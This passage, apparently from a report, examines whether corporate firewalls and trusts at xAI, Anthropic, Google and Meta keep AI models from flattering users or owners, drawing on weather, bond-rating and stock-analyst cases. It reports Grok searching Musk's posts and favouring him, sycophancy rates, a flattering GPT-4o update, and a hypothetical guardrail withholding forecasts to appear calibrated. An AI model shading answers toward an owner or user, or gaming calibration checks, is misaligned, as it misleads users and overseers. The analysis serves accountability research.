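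Whether keeping research close to products makes better models is also unclear. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Google's strongest released model trailed the best from several rivals, including Meta, on an independent index. One engineer blamed Google's preoccupation with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding. Meta, however, had recovered from Llama 4 after its own reorganization, which suggests that closeness may help. Both companies also changed their leaders and spent heavily on computing, so it is hard to attribute their results to how they organized research.

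### The three tests

Neither laboratory had much legal independence. FAIR was a department of Meta, and Alphabet refused DeepMind the independent structure it wanted. DeepMind's health review panel, the most visible outside check on either laboratory, lasted about two years before Google's reorganization made it redundant.

DeepMind's free release of AlphaFold is one good example of the lab putting principle ahead of commercial interests. Scientific American reported that the release caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. It is harder to tell whether FAIR gave away software on principle, since doing so also helped Meta recruit researchers and spread its own tools.

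The 2014 terms reportedly banned military uses, but in February 2025 Google removed a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Without the text of the terms, outsiders can't tell whether the ban covered a model that the merged laboratory built a decade later.

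There is almost no evidence about how separating research from products affected the models' answers. DeepMind and FAIR made or received promises about data, publication and independence, but none about agreeable answers. Their history helps estimate how long separation lasts, although the two laboratories faced the same competitor at the same time, which makes them closer to one case than two. It doesn't show whether Gemini became more flattering after the app team joined DeepMind in October 2024. Researchers could compare versions from before and after the move, but those versions also differ in size, data and training methods.

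Meta tested private variants of Llama 4 on Arena while its generative AI group, not FAIR, was in charge of Llama. FAIR was still a separate laboratory, which gave its researchers some protection, but the models that most people used came from the generative AI group.

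## How have benefit-company status and trusts fared at xAI and Anthropic?

xAI and Anthropic never had a separate research laboratory to protect, because each company has trained its own models and sold them from early on. Both relied on a public purpose written into their legal form. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up the status about 14 months later. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation in Delaware. It added a trust with the power to choose directors in 2023, and it kept both arrangements when it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

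### xAI's 14 months as a benefit corporation

Musk formed xAI on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's business register. The next month he said that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". xAI's legal purpose was much vaguer. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, it was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". It did not mention truth, so a shareholder would have struggled to use it against a chatbot that flattered people. Nevada law also required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report.

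By 9 May 2024 xAI was no longer a benefit corporation, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *xAI quietly drops public accountability tag*. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, in an earlier case than the one he lost in 2026. xAI did not announce the change. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) found it in the company's filings, and CNBC reported it in August 2025. According to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report, xAI also never published the expected impact reports. One of Musk's lawyers still called xAI a public benefit corporation in a court filing in May 2025, apparently unaware of the change.

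LASST helped organize the Not For Private Gain campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, so it is not a neutral observer. But its claim rests on public records, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* also cites the filings. LASST concludes that benefit-company status is not a robust way to make AI safe. The xAI case supports this, at least for companies with a dominant founder, who can easily cancel the promise.

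On 28 March 2025 xAI merged with Musk's social network X, and the new paperwork did not restore its benefit-company status. X earns money from advertising, so Grok's developer now had a large business that depended on people returning. That August, Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026 and raised $75 billion from a stock listing in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI clearly fails the first of the three tests, which is whether the legal form survived.

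### Grok and its owner

A company's owner, as well as its users, may want a particular answer. The table lists the best-known cases in which Grok favored Musk or Musk objected to its answers.

| Date | What happened | Explanation from xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's standing instructions included an order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee had added the order without asking anyone |
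| May 2025 | Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in answers to unrelated questions | Someone had made an unauthorized change to the instructions |
| June 2025 | Musk objected when Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016 | The answer was false and repeated what the "legacy media" said |
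| July 2025 | Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions | Asked for its opinion, the model looked for the views of xAI or Musk |
| November 2025 | Grok ranked Musk above famous athletes and thinkers | Users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts |

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions, which made later changes easier to spot. But when the programmer Simon Willison examined the instructions, he found no order to consult Musk that would explain Grok 4's searches. He thought the model had probably inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should look up his opinions, and xAI later gave a similar explanation. If so, an auditor who read every instruction at xAI could still have missed the problem.

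The New York Times described a more direct kind of pressure in September 2025. In July, a user had asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok answered misinformation. Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised a fix. The next day Grok named low birth rates, which Musk has worried about publicly for years. The Times also put 41 questions from a political survey to several versions of Grok. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

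An owner who complains may be right, and an AI company should correct its model's mistakes. But a change is suspect when it follows the complaint without new evidence. The question about political violence, unlike the one about Western civilization, has a checkable answer, and researchers' databases at the time generally supported Grok's answer.

Ordinary accuracy tests would be poor at detecting this kind of bias in a predictor, because it would affect only the few questions the owner cares about. Suppose a predictor answers 10,000 questions, and 50 of them concern its owner's companies, such as whether a rocket will fly on schedule. If staff raise each of those 50 forecasts 20 percentage points above the correct figure, the expected Brier score across all the questions worsens by only 0.0002, half as much as if they had added 2 points to every forecast. To detect the bias, a tester would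 have to examine the subjects that matter to the owner separately.

A ban on approval signals wouldn't stop an owner either, since he can ask an engineer to change the data or the release code. A firewall would need to give someone else control over changes to both and protect that person from dismissal. Musk's stated aim of seeking the truth did neither, and nobody outside xAI had a right to enforce it.

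### The trustees at Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives outsiders a form of control. It has five seats, one of which is empty. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four current trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

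Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have chosen their successors since. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must tell a committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. This is an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, whose assets grow with the value of OpenAI.

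Only Shah remains of the first five trustees. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, the same month LawZero named him as a director, and was no longer on the trust by October. AI organizations evidently draw on a small circle of people to guard their missions.

The current trustees know a lot about public health, foreign policy, economics and physics. Unlike Christiano, none is known mainly for studying how approval signals change a model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the registration statement Anthropic filed before its listing, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

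### Choosing directors and little else

The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel" and describes the trust as a way to help balance its duties as a public benefit corporation. But Anthropic also states in the filing that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees can't halt a release, though Fried and Reiter found that they are entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions.

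Suppose Anthropic was about to release a version of Claude that gave the café owner 48% instead of 40%. To stop the release, the trustees would have to find out about the change, decide that 8 points mattered, and persuade their directors to act or replace them with directors who would. They might have little time, since OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update reached all its users in two days.

The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's board seats in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie, so the trust lost its majority for at least four months. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*,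 an older LessWrong page, a critic had already complained that the trust had not replaced two departed trustees or filled a vacant board seat.

Outsiders can't be sure which of Anthropic's directors the trust elected and which the shareholders elected. In the spring, Fried and Reiter listed the company's president, Daniela Amodei, among the trust's four directors and Chris Liddell among those elected by shareholders. By October, loops had them the other way around, but had to infer Liddell's position by elimination. The trust agreement was not public either.

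Neither the trust nor the directors it elected are known to have publicly overruled Anthropic's management. The trustees may have settled disagreements in private, as the board of Ben & Jerry's did for two decades, or they may have had none. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic has avoided a public crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, but they can't tell whether the trust's design, the people involved or the company's youth explains it.

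Anthropic (2026) published a report on its progress toward its public benefit, with a closing commentary from the trustees, and plans to publish one every year. That is more than xAI did. The report's five main headings include solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits, but none is specifically about truthful answers or engagement.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Fried and Reiter call the stockholders' power to change the trust without the trustees' consent a "kill switch". When they wrote, Anthropic had not disclosed how large a majority this required, but its advisers had written that the required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism. They think investors are more likely to use it against trustees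 who seem unreasonable. Investors might well think trustees unreasonable for delaying a popular product because its forecasts were a few points too optimistic.

The listing shifted power toward Anthropic's seven founders. Together they hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days. Employees have Class E shares, which carry votes on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

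This protects Claude from some stock-market pressure. A hedge fund that wanted a more agreeable chatbot could buy shares and complain, but it could not vote out the board. But the founders and employees also have money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A product decision that raised the share price by 1% would add $200 million to each founder's holding. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would still leave them $40 million of that gain.

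Suppliers have other ways to apply pressure. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and four other companies bought $26 billion of nonvoting shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. He found no evidence that suppliers have used their contracts to pressure the company. Still, Anthropic has to keep growing to meet these commitments, however its trustees vote.

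### Advertising and feedback at Anthropic

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep advertising out of Claude, about a month after OpenAI announced tests of ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic said users would not see sponsored links beside their conversations and advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. It also said ads would strengthen the incentive to increase engagement, even though the most helpful conversation is sometimes a short one.

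The promise removes one engagement incentive, but others remain. Subscribers can cancel if they dislike Claude's answers, and developers pay according to how much text the model processes, so heavier use brings in more money. The promise also cost Anthropic fairly little, because the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and paying subscribers. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing its mind and said it would explain its reasons if it did.

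Anthropic's rules on training data have moved in the other direction. Until August 2025, it generally did not train its models on consumers' conversations. It then asked users of its free and individual paid plans whether to allow this, with the setting switched on by default. For those who agreed, it extended the storage period from 30 days to five years. Business customers kept their old terms. If users who refuse click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, Anthropic may still train on that conversation, because it treats the click as permission.

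Conversations can contain useful evidence of mistakes, so training on them does not necessarily make a model flatter people. In its published constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic also instructs the model to avoid sycophancy. But OpenAI's published rules already forbade sycophancy before it released the flattering GPT-4o update. Anthropic has not disclosed how much weight, if any, user ratings carry in Claude's rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether it has made the same mistake.

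### Safety promises under competition

Anthropic's best-known voluntary commitment was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in 2023. The company promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of danger until it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the range of attackers its security had to withstand.

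Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter quote. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time that stopping while rivals raced ahead would not help anyone.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable for dangers that a rival would create anyway. It also means that the commitment depended on competitors' behavior and would have constrained Anthropic most when it was most expensive to keep. Under the earlier versions, the board could change the policy after consulting the trust, without its consent. A company could likewise drop a promise never to select a model by how often users return, once a rival gained users by doing so.

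The same month, Anthropic kept a different commitment by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, which endangered its business with defense contractors as well as its government work. Anthropic therefore partly passes the second test, on whether anyone acted on a commitment when doing so hurt the business. But management made that decision in public, and there is no sign that the trust had to insist on it. There is no known comparable case of Anthropic accepting lower usage to keep Claude's answers honest.

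It is hard to find a public-purpose commitment that xAI kept at a commercial cost. Grok has lost goodwill through some of its bluntness, but Musk presents that bluntness as a selling point.

### Sycophancy scores

Published figures for the two companies come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. In November 2025, xAI published a sycophancy rate of 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. Grok 4 had scored 7%. xAI had gradually released test versions of Grok 4.1 to users over two weeks, and reported that people preferred it to the previous model in about 65% of blind comparisons.

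One would expect this pattern if users reward agreeableness, but Grok 4.1 differed from Grok 4 in other ways too, and the comparisons don't show why people liked it. The pattern suggests that xAI has to worry about its users as well as its owner. Grok 4.1 is now a year old, so its scores are weak evidence about xAI's current models.

Legal form can't explain the difference between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, because xAI released both after dropping its benefit-company status. It also can't explain the gap that Shapira and colleagues found between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, because Anthropic released both under the same trust.

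To measure the effect of governance, researchers would need to know which training decisions the directors or trustees changed and what the model would have been like without those changes. Neither company has published that information. xAI fails the third test because Grok looked up its owner's opinions before giving its own. Anthropic's result is unknown, since a low score would not prove that commercial pressure was absent and a high score could come from an ordinary training mistake.

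## Have such walls worked in other trades that sell judgement?

AI companies publish too little for outsiders to tell whether a trust or a charter has changed a model's answers. Weather forecasters, bond raters and share analysts have much longer records, which researchers can use to check judgements against later events or to compare people who had a financial stake in a judgement with people who didn't. The evidence on web search is weaker because it consists of emails that came out in court, but search is the business most like running a chatbot.

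### Rain forecasts

A chance of rain is the kind of output a predictor would give, and it can be checked within a day. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) tested the forecasts of a commercial broadcaster whose cable network reached more than 87 million American households. Nobody archived the forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied them from the channel's website every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They chose one place in each state, then dropped eight because the nearest weather station was too far away or at a very different elevation. That left 42 places and 169,163 forecasts, made up to nine days ahead.

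Forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but the low ones were not. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. If the true rate had been 20% and the forecasts independent, luck would typically have moved the result by about 0.6 percentage points. Forecasting 20% when the real chance is 5.5% raises the expected Brier score from 0.052 to 0.073. Same-day forecasts averaged 5.2 points too high overall and 8.6 points too high from April to September.

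The channel's method should have pushed the figures the other way. It used the highest hourly chance of rain as its forecast for a 12-hour day, and the chance of rain at some point in the day is at least as high as the chance in any single hour.

People often suggest a commercial reason for this excess. Unexpected rain may annoy viewers more than an unexpected dry day, so a channel that wants to keep them has a reason to round small chances of rain up. Bickel and Kim suspect the editing software instead and don't mention this motive. The channel's forecasters edited a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves, and the software made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit. It counted any chance below about 30% as a dry forecast, so it apparently treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. *Comparing NWS PoP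 Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, a later study by Bickel, Floehr and Kim, also attributes the channel's results to its "forecasting policies and tools".

This explanation relies on what a meteorologist at the channel told Bickel and Kim about its methods. It and the commercial explanation may both be right, since a company has little reason to fix a tool if its customers don't mind the errors. The data can't separate the two, because every forecast came from the same company with the same interest in its audience.

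Some of the errors are hard to explain as flattery. Forecasters rarely edited the figures for more than six days ahead. For the eighth day, the computers gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Perhaps someone thought 50% sounded indecisive. These forecasts were less accurate than repeating the usual frequency of rain would have been.

Government forecasters provide a rough comparison. A skill score is the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score is lower than that of someone who always gives the usual frequency of rain. Bickel and Kim cite an average of about 31% for an older sample of forecasts by the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster. The Weather Channel scored 36% for the same day, 32% for the next day and 24% for the day after that, so the government was not clearly better at short range. The channel did lag in the warm months,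 scoring 22.5% for the same day, compared with 37% in an earlier study by the forecasting researchers Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler. But these forecasts come from different periods, so the gaps are poor evidence about the effect of having viewers to please.

The weather case therefore shows how outsiders can find a bias in published probabilities without the forecaster's permission, but not how a firewall affects that bias. This kind of check also depends on learning the outcomes quickly. Bickel and Kim needed 14 months to collect their data, while the first five-year café forecasts would take five years to check.

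### Who pays for a bond rating

A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The rating agencies Moody's and S&P used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*).

The gap between the two dates created a natural experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. A recession or a bad year for an industry should affect both agencies' opinions of a bond, so the comparison largely removes its effect. While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. For example, using invented numbers, if S&P had rated bonds 0.3 of a grade below Moody's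 before 1974 and level with Moody's afterward, the estimated effect of the switch would be 0.3 of a grade.

S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This is their most persuasive result, because if S&P had simply become more optimistic in 1974, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

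Still, this was a single switch by one agency more than half a century ago, and higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying. Agreement with Moody's can't show which ratings were more accurate, because issuers were already paying Moody's. To find out, researchers would have to compare the ratings with how many of the bonds were repaid.

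Rating agencies also have a reputation to protect. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs. investor-paid ratings* describes the argument that an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee is worth risking it. The paper notes that several studies have nevertheless found that ratings differ depending on who pays. Reputation is probably a weaker restraint when the bias is small, because investors may need years of defaults to notice it.

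Making investors pay again could introduce a different bias. Investors who already own a bond want it rated high, while those betting against it want it rated low. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants playing the part of a rating agency leaned toward their client's position. They leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the participants didn't have an agency's reputation to lose.

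The bond case resembles selling a guardrail to an AI company that wants few interruptions. It also applies to a café owner who pays for her own forecast, because she has signed a lease and so has a stake in the result. Professional bond investors might notice a flattering rating, but she probably wouldn't notice a flattering forecast. Ratings are also harder to check than a predictor's outputs, because a grade such as "A" has no stated probability of default.

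### The wall inside the investment banks

Share analysts at investment banks tell investors which shares to buy or sell, but the banks also earn fees from many of the companies the analysts judge, for example by selling new shares for them. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, cites a study in which "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by 35 to 1 at their peak.

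Investigators said that some banks let their bankers influence analysts' pay, and that bankers implicitly promised clients favorable research. According to NYU Law's *Defendant Name* page on Merrill Lynch, the government's complaint alleged that the bank's analysts published reports on five internet companies that contradicted the negative opinions they expressed in private. Similarly, a company that controlled the release code could publish something different from an honest predictor's actual judgement.

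Ten banks settled with federal and state authorities in April 2003, and two more followed in 2004. The payments came to more than $1.4 billion. The banks had to put analysts and bankers in physically separate departments and restrict communication between them. They could no longer base an analyst's pay on banking revenue, let bankers help decide which companies analysts covered, or send analysts to win banking business. Each bank also had to hire an independent monitor. Self-regulatory organizations, which the industry runs under government supervision, enforced weaker rules for the rest of the industry.

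*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations from before and after September 2002, when the first new rules were in place. Before then, analysts whose firm had recently sold a company's shares were more likely than other analysts to recommend buying them. By the end of 2004 this difference had largely disappeared, but analysts whose firms did business with the company were still reluctant to publish negative recommendations.

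Many firms also replaced their five-grade scale with a three-grade one. "Buy" recommendations became rarer and more informative. Neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative, and recommendations overall became less informative. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and Kadan judged that the regulations had "partially achieved their goal".

A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of the new rules from that of the collapse of internet shares. According to the GAO, the ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations fell from 35:1 to 3:1 by June 2003, but the decline began in mid-2000, almost two years before the first rules, and analysts had many other reasons to become more pessimistic.

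*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarizes a better comparison by Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller. They studied the 12 banks in the settlement and other banks between 1998 and 2009. They measured how far each recommendation was above or below the median for the same share, then compared analysts whose bank did business with the company with those whose bank did not. Because all the banks went through the same market crash, the crash alone can't easily explain a difference between the settlement banks and the others.

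At the 12 banks in the settlement, the extra optimism about clients fell by as much as 81%. At the other banks it stayed strong, with more frequent positive recommendations and less frequent negative ones. Larocque concludes that the industry-wide rules were largely ineffective at large banks outside the settlement. This is less encouraging than Kadan and colleagues' result, perhaps because her team counted more kinds of business, including bond sales and advice on mergers.

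The remaining optimism at the 12 banks seemed to come from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. New analysts showed none, and by the end of the period it had disappeared. A predictor trained before a company built its firewall would also keep the biases it had learned. Separating it from the sales staff wouldn't remove them, so the company would have to retrain or replace it.

However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of separating staff, because the 12 banks had also paid large penalties and knew that monitors and a court were watching. Larocque thinks the settlement led these banks to expect worse consequences for biased research. That could also explain why bias persisted at banks with only the weaker rules.

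### Ways around the wall

Analysts at the 12 banks could not receive a share of banking fees, but their pay could depend on the bank's overall profit, which included those fees. People interviewed by the GAO also pointed out that analysts and bankers could talk outside the office. One bank told examiners that its electronic filter had failed to block messages between the two groups for nearly nine months.

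Most of the people the GAO interviewed thought the reforms had worked. Regulators cited how few cases they had brought. Between 2005 and 2010, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's main self-regulator, and its predecessors checked compliance with the analyst rules in 791 routine examinations. They found deficiencies, mostly minor, in 309, and FINRA took ten enforcement actions over conflicts between research and banking. The low number of cases is weak evidence that the reforms worked, since it could also mean that examiners missed violations.

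Making analysts more independent did not reliably improve their advice. The GAO reviewed four studies of whether recommendations had become more informative to investors, and only one found an improvement. Of two studies of earnings forecasts, one found that the forecasts became less inflated after the settlement, but the other found that investment-bank analysts became less accurate compared with other analysts. A firewall around a predictor could likewise remove a reason to flatter users without making its forecasts more accurate.

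Economists also disagree about how much harm the biased recommendations did. Some argue that investors lost little because share prices already allowed for analysts' optimism. But the GAO cites a study that found a transfer of wealth from individual investors to institutions while the biased research was coming out. Professional investors can learn to read "buy" as "hold", but someone who asks a chatbot about a café is more like an individual investor.

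### The settlement ends after 22 years

The banks could ask for changes to the settlement after five years, and in 2010 a court removed many of the terms that industry rules already covered. In 2015 FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which deals with analysts' conflicts of interest across the industry. The banks argued that such rules made the remaining restrictions unnecessary, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025).

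The Securities and Exchange Commission agreed to the change on 5 December 2025 and said it considered it to be in the public interest (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). Eleven days later Judge Jennifer Rochon ended the remaining restrictions on Merrill Lynch, and NYU Law records the same order for Morgan Stanley.

Rule 2241 still applies to these banks, but it is looser about communication between analysts and bankers, and it may soon be loosened further. In October 2026 FINRA listed a plan to "streamline" its research rules among its priorities. *Form Meets Function*, from the industry's trade association SIFMA, proposes replacing some specific disclosures about conflicts with a standard statement that a firm may do business with the companies it covers. Regulators can't remove the rules entirely, because a 2002 law requires rules on analysts' conflicts.

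The end of the settlement may eventually show which part of it mattered. Analysts' optimism about clients should slowly return at these banks if the restrictions kept them honest, but it may not if the settlement permanently changed whom the banks hire and how they train them. Either way, an AI company that accepted a court-enforced firewall today could spend the next two decades asking the court to remove it.

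### The search team and the revenue target

Google sells ads beside its search results, and it has long said that the people who rank the results work separately from the people who sell the ads. Search Engine Journal quotes an earlier assurance of a "strong separation between the two sides". Google set up this arrangement itself, and no court or monitor enforced it.

In 2023 the trial in United States v. Google, an antitrust case, made public internal Google emails from 2019. On 5 February of that year Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, sent colleagues an email headed "Search revenue code yellow", which the U.S. Department of Justice has released. Google uses "code yellow" for an urgent problem that several teams must work on together. Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was ‘too involved with ads’* explains that searches had slowed and Google wanted to know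 why. A colleague forwarded the email to Ben Gomes, the head of search, and asked how they should approach the problem together.

Gomes was already uneasy about such requests. In another exchange released by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), he wrote that his team had brought in extra revenue the year before, but that the process had been "pretty iffy". A fellow manager wrote that search was "the revenue engine of the company" and revenue was weak, so such requests seemed to be the new reality of their jobs.

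Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse* reports that Gomes also feared his staff were becoming "too involved with ads" and that this would hurt both Google and its product. In March he wrote that the search team was "getting too close to the money". By May the pressure had reached Chrome, Google's web browser. In an exchange released by the U.S. Department of Justice, a Chrome manager told Dischler he hoped changes to the suggestions in the browser's address bar would increase searches. He resisted undoing another change because he feared a short-term gain would do greater damage later.

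Google replied that its ordinary search results "are not affected by our ads systems", or by the ads that appear with them, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). It also argued that it had won about 90% of the search market because its product was better.

Google's reply may be entirely true without addressing Gomes's worry, because a company can keep advertisers away from the ranking of results and still ask the search team to help meet a revenue target. The number of searches, the measure at issue in 2019, is similar to the return visits that OpenAI's product team watched. It is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since someone who doesn't find the answer at once may search three times instead of once.

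However, the emails don't show that anyone at Google made search results worse to earn more money. Government lawyers chose them to help win a case, and the emails record what managers feared rather than what users received. Gomes's objections may even suggest that the separation was working, since he evidently felt free to make them. The example is mainly useful for showing how pressure can bypass a promise about answers. OpenAI's promise to keep ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers could be bypassed in the same way.

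### Changing the payer or separating the staff

These cases don't show that changing who pays works better than separating staff. The bond study measured the effect of shifting payment to the party with the conflict of interest, and reversing that shift might not have an equal and opposite effect. Investors have their own preferences about ratings, as café owners do about forecasts. The best payer for a predictor would be someone who doesn't care which answer it gives. A government that pays for weather forecasts comes close, but the old Weather Service figures are too rough to show how much this helps.

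The settlement physically separated analysts from bankers, and it also cut the link between analysts' pay and banking fees, so the banking side of each bank was no longer effectively paying analysts for favorable opinions. An AI company that separated its researchers from its product managers but gave both groups a bonus for user growth would be copying the less important half of the arrangement.

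Bias can also survive in what people leave out. Affiliated analysts no longer recommended their banks' clients more often than other analysts did, but they remained slow to criticize them. A tester who looked only at "buy" recommendations would have concluded that the bias was gone. A guardrail that withheld discouraging forecasts would have a similar effect. Suppose a predictor makes calibrated forecasts for 100 cafés, half at 30% and half at 60%. If the guardrail releases all the 60% forecasts but only ten of the 30% ones, every published forecast is still calibrated, but the average rises from 45% to 55%.

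An outside enforcer seems to have mattered a great deal. The banks that faced a court, penalties and monitors reduced their bias far more than the banks that faced only the industry's rules. Google's arrangement depended on managers such as Gomes being willing to object, and outsiders learned of his objections four years later through an unrelated lawsuit.

But even a determined enforcer needs judgements to compare. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller could measure bias because analysts at many banks had published opinions on the same shares. Jiang and colleagues had two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. If a supplier sold a guardrail privately to AI companies and kept the guardrail's probabilities confidential, no outsider could make a similar comparison.

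## How could outsiders check that a firewall holds?

Outsiders who can question a predictor can test it by asking the same question several times and changing only what the asker hopes to hear. If the forecast changes, something other than evidence changed it. This test requires neither a rival's forecasts nor access to the company's records. However, it can't show who chose the checkpoint or why, so someone has to investigate that from inside the company.

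### Changing only the hope

The asker's stated hope must contain no information about the answer. A café owner's hope for her café is a poor choice, because she may know something about the business. Suppose instead that three people ask whether parliament will pass a certain bill this year. The first gives no preference, the second says she drew "yes" in an office sweepstake and would love to win, and the third says the same but drew "no". The draw was random, so all three should get the same forecast, but in this invented example their forecasts differ.

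| Asker | Forecast | Odds | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62% | 1.63 to 1 | 0 |
| Hopes for yes | 74% | 2.85 to 1 | +0.56 |
| Hopes for no | 51% | 1.04 to 1 | −0.45 |

Suppose the testers repeat this with many bills that each have a 62% chance, and 62% of them pass. If the two hopeful groups are equal in size, their average forecast is 62.5%, only half a point too high. A company that published this average would look almost perfectly calibrated, although one group heard forecasts 12 points too high and the other 11 points too low.

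A more careful check would group the forecasts by their stated probability. It would catch the problem here, because only 62% of the bills with a 74% forecast would pass. But when askers want different answers, the errors can mostly cancel out. Someone hoping for "yes" might hear 74% about a bill with a 62% chance, while someone hoping for "no" hears 74% about a bill with an 82% chance. If the two cases are equally common, about 72% of the bills with a 74% forecast pass, and the forecasts look only two points too high. Testers therefore have to split the results by what the asker wanted.

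Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), show how strongly the predictor treated the hope as evidence. Evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. A shift of +0.56 multiplies the odds by 1.74, so the predictor reacted to the slip of paper as it should react to news that is 1.74 times as likely to appear when a bill is going to pass as when it isn't.

A shift of this size can look small in percentage points when the forecast is near 0% or 100%. The same +0.56 would move a forecast only from 95% to 97%, or from 1% to 1.7%, but the second change matters a great deal if the forecast is a guardrail's estimate of harm. Testers should also ignore the signs of the shifts when averaging them. Otherwise, +0.56 and −0.45 average about 0.05, which again looks harmless, instead of 0.50.

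### What the test can find

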